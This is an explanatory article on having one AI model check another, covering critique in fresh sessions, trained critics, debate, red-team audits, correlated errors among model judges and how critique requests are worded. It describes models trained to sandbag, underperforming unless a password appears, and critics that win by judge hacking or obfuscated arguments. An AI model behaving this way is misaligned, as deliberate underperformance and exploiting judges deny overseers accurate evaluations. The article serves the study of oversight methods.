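# Having one AI model check another: critique between sessions, debate, and red and blue teams

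## Using a second model to check work you cannot judge

A large language model can write a program or a proof faster than its users can read it, and users cannot check some of what it writes at all. One remedy is to ask a second model what is wrong with the work. People do this informally by pasting text from one chat window into another. Researchers have built more formal versions, in which models argue before a judge, earn rewards for finding errors, or search for faults that someone planted.

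Suppose a user asks a model for a Python program that serves files from one folder, `/safedir`, and refuses requests for files elsewhere. The model returns 200 lines of code that run and serve the right files. But one line tests only whether the requested path begins with the characters `/safedir`, so the program will also serve `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, which is in a different folder. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows a critic model flagging this mistake in code that ChatGPT had written. The user in this example doesn't know enough about file paths to notice the mistake, and seeing the program work doesn't reveal it. A non-mathematician given a long proof with one invalid step is in the same position.

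Scalable oversight refers to methods by which a weaker overseer supervises a system whose work it cannot fully evaluate alone. The overseer may be a person, as in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), or a less capable model, as in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025). The overseer is weaker only relative to the task. The user of the file program, for example, may be an excellent accountant.

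The author is the model whose work needs checking; debate papers call it the proposer, the generator or Alice. The critic, often called Bob in those papers, is the model that looks for faults in the author's work. The judge is the person or model that reads the exchange and decides whether the work is right. When someone pastes a program from one chat window into another, that person is the judge.

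Ground truth is the correct verdict, known from a source other than the models and the judge. For the file program, the user could get it by requesting `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` and checking whether the program returns the file. That test takes a minute, but without a critique the user has no reason to think of it. A good critique turns a fault the user cannot see into a claim they can test. Some critiques are harder to test. If the critic says that the program might corrupt its records under heavy load, the user now has a second piece of work they cannot judge.

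### What two sessions of one model share

A session is one conversation with a model. Every session uses the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, but each has its own text. Nothing from one session reaches another unless a person or software copies it across. Song (2026) points out in *Cross-Context Review* that this is true whether the sessions are a second or a year apart.

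The session that produced the file program contains the user's instructions, the abandoned drafts, and perhaps a paragraph in which the model explained why its path check was safe. Song puts such working sessions at 50,000 tokens or more (a token is a word or part of one), compared with about 5,000 or fewer for the finished piece alone. A fresh session starts with only the program and a request to review it, so any habit the model has of defending its earlier decisions has less effect. But the fresh session uses the same weights, so it still has whatever gap in training led the model to write the faulty line.

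A later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), separates the things a reviewer can share with the model whose work it checks. A reviewer in the original conversation shares that model's training data, weights and context. A reviewer in a new session doesn't share the context. A model from another developer also has different weights, but Song cautions that its training data may not differ and its mistakes may not be independent. The choice of what to give the reviewer matters too. If it receives the program without the original request, it must infer from the code alone that files outside `/safedir` are off limits.

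Shared weights matter because of correlated errors and self-preference. Correlated errors are mistakes that two models make together more often than they would if their errors were independent. If two models each get 20 of 100 tasks wrong, they would both fail on about 4 if their errors were independent. If their errors were fully correlated, they would fail on the same 20, and the second model would correct none of the first model's mistakes. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Song expects self-preference to weaken in a fresh session, where the reviewer isn't told that it wrote the piece, but did not measure this.

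### Four arrangements and their uses

A second model's opinion can help a user decide today whether to run one program. It can also serve as a reward in training, where an algorithm adjusts the author model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) make this distinction in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, and observe that much research on oversight concerns training signals, while at deployment the overseer is often a person with one answer to accept or refuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the cheaper AI system that does the overseeing a judge or reward model in training and a monitor at deployment. A blind spot in the checker can lead a single user to accept one bad program, but in training it can teach the author model to produce the errors the checker misses. Researchers also use the same procedures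 to measure how well an oversight method works on cases where they already have the answers.

Cross-session critique means giving one session's output to another session, of the same or a different model, and asking it to find faults. Users normally do this once, on a single answer. In the procedure Song describes, the user extracts the finished program, discards the conversation, and opens a new session with only the program and a standard prompt to check for factual accuracy, internal consistency, fitness for the intended setting, possible misreadings and omissions. The findings are then used to revise the program. For the file program, the critic might return six complaints, one of them about the path check, and the user has to decide which deserve attention. No reward depends on the outcome, and the critic retains whatever habits its general training gave it, including any tendency to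 be agreeable.

A critic can be trained for this job. At OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. Contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, noting whether each caught the known bug and whether it invented others. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning used its predictions to train the critic towards higher scores. The critic, CriticGPT, started from the same saved weights as the ChatGPT models in the study. Given the file program, it would quote the faulty line and attach a comment. It therefore critiques single answers, but these can include answers that human raters score to train the author model. The project's purpose was to help such raters. The critic then affects the training reward through a person, who may accept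 or delete its comments.

Debate is a contest in which two models argue before a judge and each earns a reward for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a way to train models in *AI safety via debate*. After training, the author can answer without a debate, so the user of the file program might never see one. The natural form for a single piece of work is proposer-critic debate, in which the author offers an answer and a critic responds before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, and their rules apply directly to the file program. One model plays both roles under different prompts, and neither the opponent nor the judge can read the reasoning behind each role's arguments. A weaker judge model, whose weights stay fixed, votes eight times. If six votes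 favour the program, the author receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both rewards then update the weights that the two roles share. Researchers also run debates without any training to measure whether the judge's verdicts improve, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) do in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

A reward for winning is only as reliable as the judge's verdict. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. For example, a critic might get a sound program rejected because its criticism is long and vehement. An obfuscated argument is a long false argument whose faulty step neither side can locate, even if one side knows the conclusion is wrong. The author might defend its program with forty linked claims about how operating systems resolve file names, and the critic might be confident that there is an error but unable to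 find it.

A technique called multi-agent debate has little in common with this one. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers, and revise over a few rounds until they agree. Other versions end in a majority vote. There is no judge, and no agent is rewarded for exposing a fault. *Debate or Vote* (2025) analyses the vote by itself. Suppose there are K possible answers, and the agents' starting beliefs favour the right one over the runner-up by a margin Δ. Once the number of agents exceeds K/Δ², the analysis gives a lower bound on the vote's chance of being right, and that bound approaches certainty as more agents join. With four answers and a margin of 0.2, the threshold is 100 agents. But voting amplifies whatever preference the agents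 already have, so if most copies would write the faulty path check, the faulty check will win the vote. Votes are also hard to count for 200-line programs, because two programs rarely match closely enough to be treated as the same answer.

In a red-team-versus-blue-team exercise, one side plants or causes a fault and the other tries to find it. To measure a critic's reliability, a red team could take twenty file-serving programs, put the path fault into some of them, and pass all twenty to a blue team that uses the critic. The score would show how far to trust the critic, but not whether any particular user's program is sound. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran such an exercise with models instead of programs. Their red team of three or four people trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging.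 The harmless models could have distracting quirks, such as frequent double negatives. A blue team of the same size had to tell the two kinds apart without knowing how any of the models had been trained. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a password. To win outright, the blue team had to put at least 90% credence on every sandbagger and at most 50% on every harmless model, and give evidence that the referee enforcing the rules found legible.

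Other arrangements also use planted faults. Like a red team, the contractors who worked on CriticGPT inserted bugs because someone has to know where a fault is to tell whether a critic found it.

| Arrangement | What separates critic from author | What earns the critic a reward | Who verifies the critique | Ground truth available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-session critique | The text each has read; also the weights, if the critic is a different model | Nothing in this task | The user | None, unless the user can run a test |
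| Trained critic | Extra training on critiques, from a common starting point | A high predicted human rating | Contractors during training; afterwards whoever reads the critique | Planted bugs during training; usually none in use |
| Debate | Role, prompt and opposed rewards; the weights may be identical | A verdict against the author | The judge, sometimes after a rebuttal from the author | None needed to compute rewards; researchers use answer keys to evaluate the result |
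| Red team versus blue team | Separate teams and a barrier to information | Finding the planted faults without accusing sound work | A referee | The red team's knowledge of what it planted |

### Scoring critics and judges

Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that are reported. Song planted five faults in each test piece. If a critic reports four faults in a piece and two match planted faults, its precision is 2/4, or 50%, and its recall is 2/5, or 40%. Either number alone is easy to inflate. For example, a critic that objected to every line of a 200-line program with five faulty lines would reach 100% recall at 2.5% precision.

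F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and it stays low when either is low. The critic with four complaints scores 44%, and the one that objects to everything scores about 5%. These scores depend on the list of known faults, so a complaint about a real sixth fault that nobody planted would count as a false alarm.

To show that a critic helps a judge, researchers need a baseline without one, such as consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer to the judge unopposed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy with human experts, each randomly assigned one of two answers to defend. Over 100 questions, the consultant defends the right answer about 50 times, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores about 50%, as does one who never does. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy, in which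 the author defends the answer it gave. This is closer to ordinary use, where a user asks the author whether the program is safe and reads its reassurances. But if 80 of the author's 100 programs are sound, a judge who approves them all is right 80% of the time without catching any of the 20 unsound ones.

Macro-F1 gives such a judge a low score. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for verdicts of "correct" and one for "incorrect". The judge that approves everything scores 89% on the sound programs and zero on the faulty ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 44%. A judge that rejects 15 of the 20 faulty programs and wrongly rejects 15 of the 80 sound ones is also right 80% of the time, but it scores 87% on the sound programs and 60% on the faulty ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 73%.

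### Origins

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) presented scalable oversight mainly as a problem of limited time. Nobody can spend hours examining every training example, so training has to rely on signals that are quicker to obtain. The 2018 debate proposal addressed cases in which the human judge lacks both the time and the ability to evaluate the work. In 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* gave human labelers critiques written by models, and Bowman and colleagues described an experimental design that uses tasks where specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current models fail. Consultancy and multi-agent debate both date from 2023, and CriticGPT followed in 2024.

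## Choosing a critic that does not share the author's mistakes

A critic helps only when it catches errors that the author missed. Suppose an author gets 20% of its answers wrong. A critic that misses 30% of those errors leaves 6% of all answers wrong and unflagged (0.20 × 0.30). A critic that misses 70% of them, because it shares the author's blind spot, leaves 14%. If neither critic ever objects to a right answer, 7% of the answers that pass the better critic are wrong, compared with 15% for the other and 20% with no critic. The two critics could do equally well on a general test of fault-finding, and their approval looks the same to the user.

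### Five kinds of independence

An author and a critic can share context, weights and training. The critic's reward for finding faults and the evidence it has also matter when choosing one.

- **Context:** the critic hasn't read the conversation in which the author produced the work.
- **Weights:** a different set of numbers produces the critique.
- **Training lineage:** the two models learned from different data and don't descend from a common base model. Two versions of one company's model have different weights but may share most of their training.
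- **Incentive:** the critic gains by exposing a fault, or at least gains nothing by approving the work.
- **Information:** the critic has evidence that the author lacked, such as the result of running the program.

Independence of context takes text away from the critic, while independence of information gives it something extra. The four arrangements supply different mixtures.

| Arrangement | Context | Weights | Training lineage | Incentive | Information |
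|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-session critique | Yes | Only with a different model | Partly, with another developer's model | No reward either way | Only if the user adds a test result or a source |
| Trained critic | Yes | Partly: CriticGPT and the ChatGPT models it criticised had a common starting point | Mostly shared in CriticGPT's case | Yes, in training | None, unless the critic has tools |
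| Debate | Partly: private reasoning, but a shared question and shared arguments | Usually none | Usually none | Yes, directly opposed | Usually none |
| Red team versus blue team | Yes, by rule | Depends on the critic the blue team uses | Depends on the critic the blue team uses | Yes | The red team knows where the faults are and the blue team doesn't |

Debate usually uses the same model in both roles, as Kenton and colleagues did, so the two sides have opposed incentives but the same knowledge. Suppose the model wrongly treats checking the first characters of a path as enough to confine a program to `/safedir`. As the author, it writes that check into the program. As the critic, it gets a higher reward if the judge rejects the program, so it searches hard for faults, but it finds nothing wrong with the check and complains instead about slow file reads and missing error messages. The author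 answers those complaints, the judge weighs them, and nobody mentions the faulty check. A critic trained only to win might attack the check anyway, but it would attack sound code just as readily, so the judge would learn little from the attack.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been below one. If any two of these models had debated one of those 51 items, neither would have started from the right answer. The answer key was the majority vote of 100 people, so people may themselves disagree about some of the 51.

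Opposed rewards can still help when a model knows enough to spot an error but doesn't use that knowledge, which often happens when a model reviews its own work.

### What a fresh session removes

The easiest check is to ask the author, in the same conversation, to recheck its answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no new evidence. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) traces the doubts about it to earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found that models' reasoning could get worse when they reconsidered without outside feedback. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A second pass lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes/no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on school mathematics and in 9 of 26 on causal inference.

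Revision can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers repaired and *h* the share of right answers spoiled, accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*. For an author that is right 80% of the time, repairing 30% of the errors gains 6 points, and spoiling 7.5% of the right answers cancels that gain. Llama-3.1-70B, already right on 89% of the reading questions, repaired 122 answers and spoiled 159. The much weaker Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on mathematics, where it had started at 17%. The prompts and settings varied from model to model, so Zhang's counts don't isolate the effect of the model. But the formula applies whenever an author accepts a critic's objections without checking them, and a more accurate author has more right answers that can be spoiled.

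A model that lets its own error pass may be unable to recognise it, or may simply not be looking. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error in the user's message and in the model's own reply. The "blind spot" is the share of the model's success that disappears when the error is its own:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

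A model that corrected 60 of 100 errors when they appeared in the user's message, but only 21 of the same errors in its own reply, would have a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open-source models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, so in most of these cases the model could have corrected itself. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which seldom show a writer correcting a mistake. Examples produced by reasoning models contain many such corrections.

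Those errors were planted, however. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because of some other obstacle, and the experiment doesn't show which. This result is closer to ordinary use than the 64.5%, because a user who opens a new session wants to catch errors the model made itself.

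In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the weights fixed and varied the context. They asked models to write patches for software problems and rate each patch's correctness from 0 to 10, and they used software tests to determine which patches worked. When a model rated patches in a new context, a working patch had about a 99% chance of being rated higher than a failing one. That chance fell to 92% when the model rated the patch as a follow-up in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. In these cases, ratings of failing patches rose most. Merely telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect, so a user gains little by pretending in the same conversation that a colleague wrote the code.

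The bias was also weaker when another model had written the patch. A developer who tests a self-checking model on a fixed set of errors it didn't make will therefore overestimate how well it checks its own work.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song asked the reviewing sessions to name every fault in a piece of work, which is harder than rating a whole patch. Claude Opus 4.6 generated 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, one for each item on Song's standard review prompt, for 150 in all. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions, for 360 reviews. A scoring program counted a complaint as correct if it was close enough to a planted error in position and wording.

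| Reviewer | What it read | F1, run 1 | F1, run 2 | F1, run 3 | Average F1 | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The piece alone | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| Same session | The whole conversation | 25.7% | 28.6% | Excluded | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Subagent given the request | The piece and the prompt that produced it | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% | 21.8% |
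| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% | 22.7% |

The first version of the paper gave the single same-session review an F1 of about 24.5% and claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later found that 92% of the complaints recorded for one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Nobody could confirm that the complaints were the model's own output, so Song excluded the run, leaving 330 reviews. The fresh session still beats a repeated review in the same session (p = 0.004). Its leads over the single same-session review (p = 0.26) and the subagent (p = 0.057) could be chance.

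Even the surviving comparison is flawed, because the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and the fresh ones in English. Writing in English may have improved the reviews, but it may have lowered their scores, since the scoring program compared the wording of each complaint with a Korean answer key. The experiment also used one model, one field and a scoring rule that another researcher might set differently. It gives a user some reason to open a new session for a second review, but doesn't establish that a fresh session works better than asking once in the original one.

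The number of errors that every condition missed matters more to a user than how the conditions ranked. The fresh session made an average of 4.5 complaints per piece. About 1.4 matched a planted error and 3.1 matched none, so it missed 3.6 of the five planted errors. It found 40% of the errors Song had classed as critical and 13% of those about the intended setting. A user who pasted the file program into a new session and got no complaint about the path check would have learned little about whether the check was safe.

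Additional passes catch some of the errors that the first one misses. When Song used the method on the paper's own draft, one fresh session found 15 errors. A later session, asked to focus on the references, found ten more, including invented or incorrect author names in seven of the 15 references. Longer exchanges seem to work less well than separate passes. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), which covers 300 sessions with the same model, a single fresh review had the best F1 on 25 of 30 pieces, while every multi-turn version added many false alarms.

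Even in separate sessions, models that can use tools may also share a folder or message board, where the critic can read the author's explanations.

### Leniency towards familiar answers

A critic in a new session has the same weights as the author, so the author's text is as predictable to the critic as it was to the author. That matters if familiarity causes self-preference. Khullar and colleagues cite work that traced self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. Models gave higher scores to text with lower perplexity, and their own output tends to have the lowest. If this explanation is right, a new session could remove a model's bias toward an earlier reply without removing its preference for its own phrasing and reasoning.

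A model's preference for its own output can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found some self-preference in all of them, though GPT-4o had relatively little. Judges built on Alibaba's Qwen models also favoured another Qwen-based model in nine of 12 pairings. A model may be right to give its own work higher marks, so studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) use tasks with verifiable answers or adjust the scores for the quality of the output. Self-preference is harmful in a critic when it leads to leniency towards wrong answers.

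Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured that leniency with 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. Each model checked its own solutions, those of other models in its family and those of models from other families. The researchers define verifier gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the author's accuracy. In the illustration at the start of this section, 93% of the answers that pass the better critic are correct, a gain of 13 points over the author's 80%. The other critic's gain is 5 points.

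Models gained least from checking their own work and most from checking work by models from another family. Strong models were more likely than weak ones to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. The more similar the text of two models' solutions was, the more of the author's wrong answers the checker accepted, even when the models came from different families.

Part of the reason may be that some models already check their work as they write a solution. Models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, respectively, and gained almost nothing from another self-check. Older families wrote such phrases in only 1% to 2% of solutions and gained more. The models in this study had at most 72 billion parameters, so they were much smaller than the largest commercial systems.

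### Measuring shared mistakes

How often two models agree is a poor measure of how much they share, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

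κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the models choose the same option when each answer is drawn from the probabilities that model assigns to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. Identical, fully confident models score 1.

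For example, two models might each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly and be certain of every answer. If the models were independent, they would agree on about 65% of the questions: 64% where both are right and 1.3% where both happen to choose the same wrong option. If they are instead both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10, κ depends on which wrong options they choose on those 10. It is 0.42 if they always choose the same one, because they then agree on 80 questions, and 0.13 if they never do, because they agree on only 70. An older measure called error consistency gives both cases the same score, because it records only whether each model was wrong. The difference matters because a critic that gets a different wrong answer from the author's at least has a reason to object.

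Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-form answers from 39 models to hard questions in 14 subjects. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Across all pairs of judge and model, scores rose with the similarity between the two, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects real quality, because good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

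A further analysis grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each only with models from other developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups, and differences in question difficulty explained little of this. The evidence is correlational, since nobody has a way to make a model less similar to others without also making it worse.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern using a simpler measure, how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on the public leaderboard HELM, the average was 60%, against 33% if they chose randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, against 13% by chance.

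Research on panels of model judges mostly uses the correlation between errors, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same items. Two models that each fail on 20 of 100 tasks both fail on 4 + 16ρ of them. If ρ were 0.42, they would both fail on about 11 tasks, so the second model would miss more than half of the first model's errors.

A user can estimate the gain from adding critics with the same number. A panel of *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ provides about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been wrong together. The panel did no better than its best member, apart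 from a 0.2-point difference on one dataset that could be noise. Three approvals from three chat windows are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

### Critics from other companies, and weaker critics

Choosing a critic from a different company helps less than one might expect. On the leaderboard with 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy added about 5.5. Models from different companies can also behave almost identically. A Google model and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

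*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found a clearer benefit from changing model family. Its judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, and its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

Among the strongest recent models, choosing a critic from a different company may no longer reduce shared errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked model judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. On 400 response pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, frontier judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5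 had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one was 0.07.

The cause of the convergence is unclear. Adjusting for how hard the items were for the small models barely changed the result. Hossain and colleagues also trained three small models with a common reinforcement learning method, and the models' errors became slightly less correlated, so that kind of training alone doesn't seem to explain the convergence.

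Despite the low correlation of 0.07, a small model checking a frontier author would raise many more false alarms than another frontier model would, because it is less accurate. In this experiment the frontier judges were right 89% of the time on average and the small ones 66%. Suppose that a frontier model makes 1,000 such choices, that a second model checks each by making its own choice, and that the averages hold for every pair. The author would get 110 choices wrong. A frontier model from another company would disagree with about 57 of those and also with about 57 of the right ones. A small open-weight model would disagree with about 62 of the wrong choices, five more than the frontier critic, but also with about 290 of the right ones, over 230 more.

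Those estimates are for verdicts given without reasons, whereas a critique can include reasons that someone can test. A critic can also sometimes find a fault that it couldn't have avoided as the author, and checking a critique can likewise be easier than writing one. A weak but different critic may be useful despite its false alarms if each complaint takes a minute to test, but it may make things worse if the user can only accept or reject the complaints on trust. Kim and colleagues found that judges working from their own answers systematically underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers wrong whenever their own answers differed.

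Panels of judges show the same trade-off. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier models, which doubled the effective number of independent judges on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the six frontier models and 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a set of safety judgements, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% compared with 68% for the panel of three. Adding weaker models seems to help when the strong ones have little advantage on the task.

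For a single critique of a frontier model's program, the evidence favours a critic of comparable strength from another model family that hasn't seen the original conversation. This critic may still share the author's mistake about file paths, because both may have learned it from similar training data.

### Evidence that neither model supplied

Information from outside the models can expose an error that all of them share. If the critic can run the file program, the result of a request doesn't depend on what the critic learned about path checks in training. A critic with a general instruction to try files in neighbouring folders would find the fault even if it saw nothing wrong with the line.

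Some tasks contain this kind of evidence. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most with mathematics and logic problems, including Sudoku, where a checker can test a finished grid against the rules without knowing how to solve it. It helped much less with questions of fact. A checker needs roughly the same knowledge to recognise a false statement about chemistry as to answer the question itself, and a model that has learned the same falsehood will accept it. A new session of the same model can't fix that, and a model from another company may not either, so the critic needs a source to consult.

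The invented author names in Song's draft are an example of this. They looked plausible, and the earlier reviewing session checked the paper's numbers, logic and structure without questioning the names. Song suggests that models seldom challenge academic citations because they can't verify them without external tools. With access to a library catalogue, even a critic with the same weights as the author could check the names in seconds.

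## Asking for a critique and training a critic

The wording of a request can change how readily a critic objects and which faults it looks for, but it can't supply knowledge the critic lacks. Suppose a user wants a critique of the file program. If the request is "Find the security faults in this program", the critic may report a few even if the program is sound, because the request assumes that faults exist. If the request is "Is this program correct?", a model that tends to agree with users may just say yes. If the request is "What is missing?", the critic will look for absent features, such as a log or a size limit, and may pass over the path check, which is present but wrong.

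### What to ask for

Asking a model to look for errors seems to work better than asking for a general review. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) cites pilot studies by Liu and Shah that suggest this for scientific papers. The paper itself studies prompts that tell the model how many errors to expect, and it concludes that these prompts distort the number the model reports. For example, a user who writes "there are probably five bugs here" may get five complaints just because the prompt mentioned five.

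In *TriAdReview*, Zhou, Dai and Ling (2026) tried much harsher instructions. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote a technical document and two other models reviewed it. One was told to act as a "devil's advocate" and challenge design decisions, the other to act as a "proposal destroyer" and look for ways the system could crash or lose data. If DeepSeek rejected a suggestion, another model was supposed to settle the dispute, but the rules sent disputes over the second reviewer's suggestions back to DeepSeek.

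The experiment tested three configurations on five tasks, with five repetitions each, for 75 runs. DeepSeek v4 Pro, one of two model scorers, gave the full system an average of 26.2 points out of 50, compared with 23.8 for DeepSeek alone, a gain of 10.1%. The other scorer, the "proposal destroyer", put the gain at 2.7%, which could be chance. Both scorers had helped to produce the documents they scored. The full system also cost seven times as much per run, and no configuration spent the same amount on extra drafts without reviewers. The scores are therefore weak evidence on whether harsh reviewing helps.

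The results for single tasks rest on five runs each, but one suggests that critique can make a document less complete. Scores rose by 27.6% on security audits but fell by 7.5% on requirements analysis, where the document has to cover every listed requirement. The "devil's advocate" proposed cutting required parts, including a sentiment analysis module, and the completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. When Zhou and colleagues told this reviewer to look for missing requirements instead, the drop shrank but didn't disappear.

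Omissions are hard to spot. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, took sound explanations of moral judgements about pictured scenes and altered some by removing a step, inserting a contradiction or inventing a detail. They had 800 people each read one explanation and say whether it contained an error. People flagged 69% of the contradictions, 66% of the inventions and only 39% of the omissions, as well as 16% of the error-free explanations. Models also had trouble spotting omissions. A critic is more likely to notice a gap if it has a list to check against. For the file program, the user could ask the critic to go through the original request line by line, quote the code that meets each requirement, and name an input that might defeat that code. For the `/safedir` rule, this would at least make the critic look for a path that gets past the check.

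Rewording the request doesn't stop a critic from inventing faults. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) added a critic to models that clean up tables of data. They call this debate, although there is no judge. When the task was to find faulty cells, the critic raised Claude 4 Sonnet's F1 from 19% to 47%, improving both precision and recall. When the task was to write a cleaning procedure, the scores of all four models tested fell by between 1.6 and 15.5 points, though no single drop was statistically significant. The critic had objected to sound steps, and the author model had removed them. This happened with every combination the researchers tried of six critic prompts and three author prompts.

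Parmar and colleagues reduce the difference to an inequality. Let *p* be the share of the author's outputs that are right to begin with, *c* the share of the critic's verdicts that are right, and *f* the share of detected errors that the author can fix. The critic helps if

*f* × *c*/(1 − *c*) > *p*/(1 − *p*)

For an author that is right 80% of the time, the right-hand side is 4. If the author can fix 60% of the errors a critic detects, the left-hand side is 3.4 for a critic whose verdicts are right 85% of the time, so that critic does harm. At 90% it is 5.4, and the critic helps. These results apply to an author that accepts every objection. Scores on the writing task finally rose 5.3 points above the author's scores alone when the critic could run code on the table and the author acted only on objections that cited evidence in the data.

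### What to show the critic

The critic needs to see the task and all of the work. *TriAdReview* cut each document to 3,000 characters before giving it to the reviewers, so something that looked missing to them may have been in the part they never saw.

Whether to show the critic the author's reasoning is a harder choice, because the reasoning can influence what the critic checks. Elasky and colleagues call it "frame inheritance" when a critic or judge accepts the author's rule or account of what should happen and tests the work against that instead of the problem statement. In some of their tasks, the solver had to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. On these puzzles, 85% to 100% of the reviews that endorsed a wrong answer showed frame inheritance. In every pairing of models, critics also endorsed wrong answers more often than they made up objections to right ones.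 On programming problems, 35% to 70% of the judge's wrong approvals, depending on the pairing, came after it had run only the test cases that the author or critic had proposed.

The file program's author might explain that its check refuses any path that doesn't begin with `/safedir`. A critic that reads this might request `/etc/passwords.txt`, see the program refuse it, and report that the check works. The explanation is accurate but doesn't mention the case where the check fails. Confident wording is a further problem when a person reads the explanation, since participants in Park and colleagues' study noticed fewer errors when the text used words like "clearly" and "without doubt".

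None of these researchers tested withholding the explanation from the critic, so the best procedure is partly a guess. A sensible one is to give the critic the original request and the program, ask it to write its own tests, and only then show it the author's explanation. A critic checking a proof has to read the reasoning, since that is what it is checking, but the user can still leave out the author's assurances that the proof is correct.

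### Learning to critique from people

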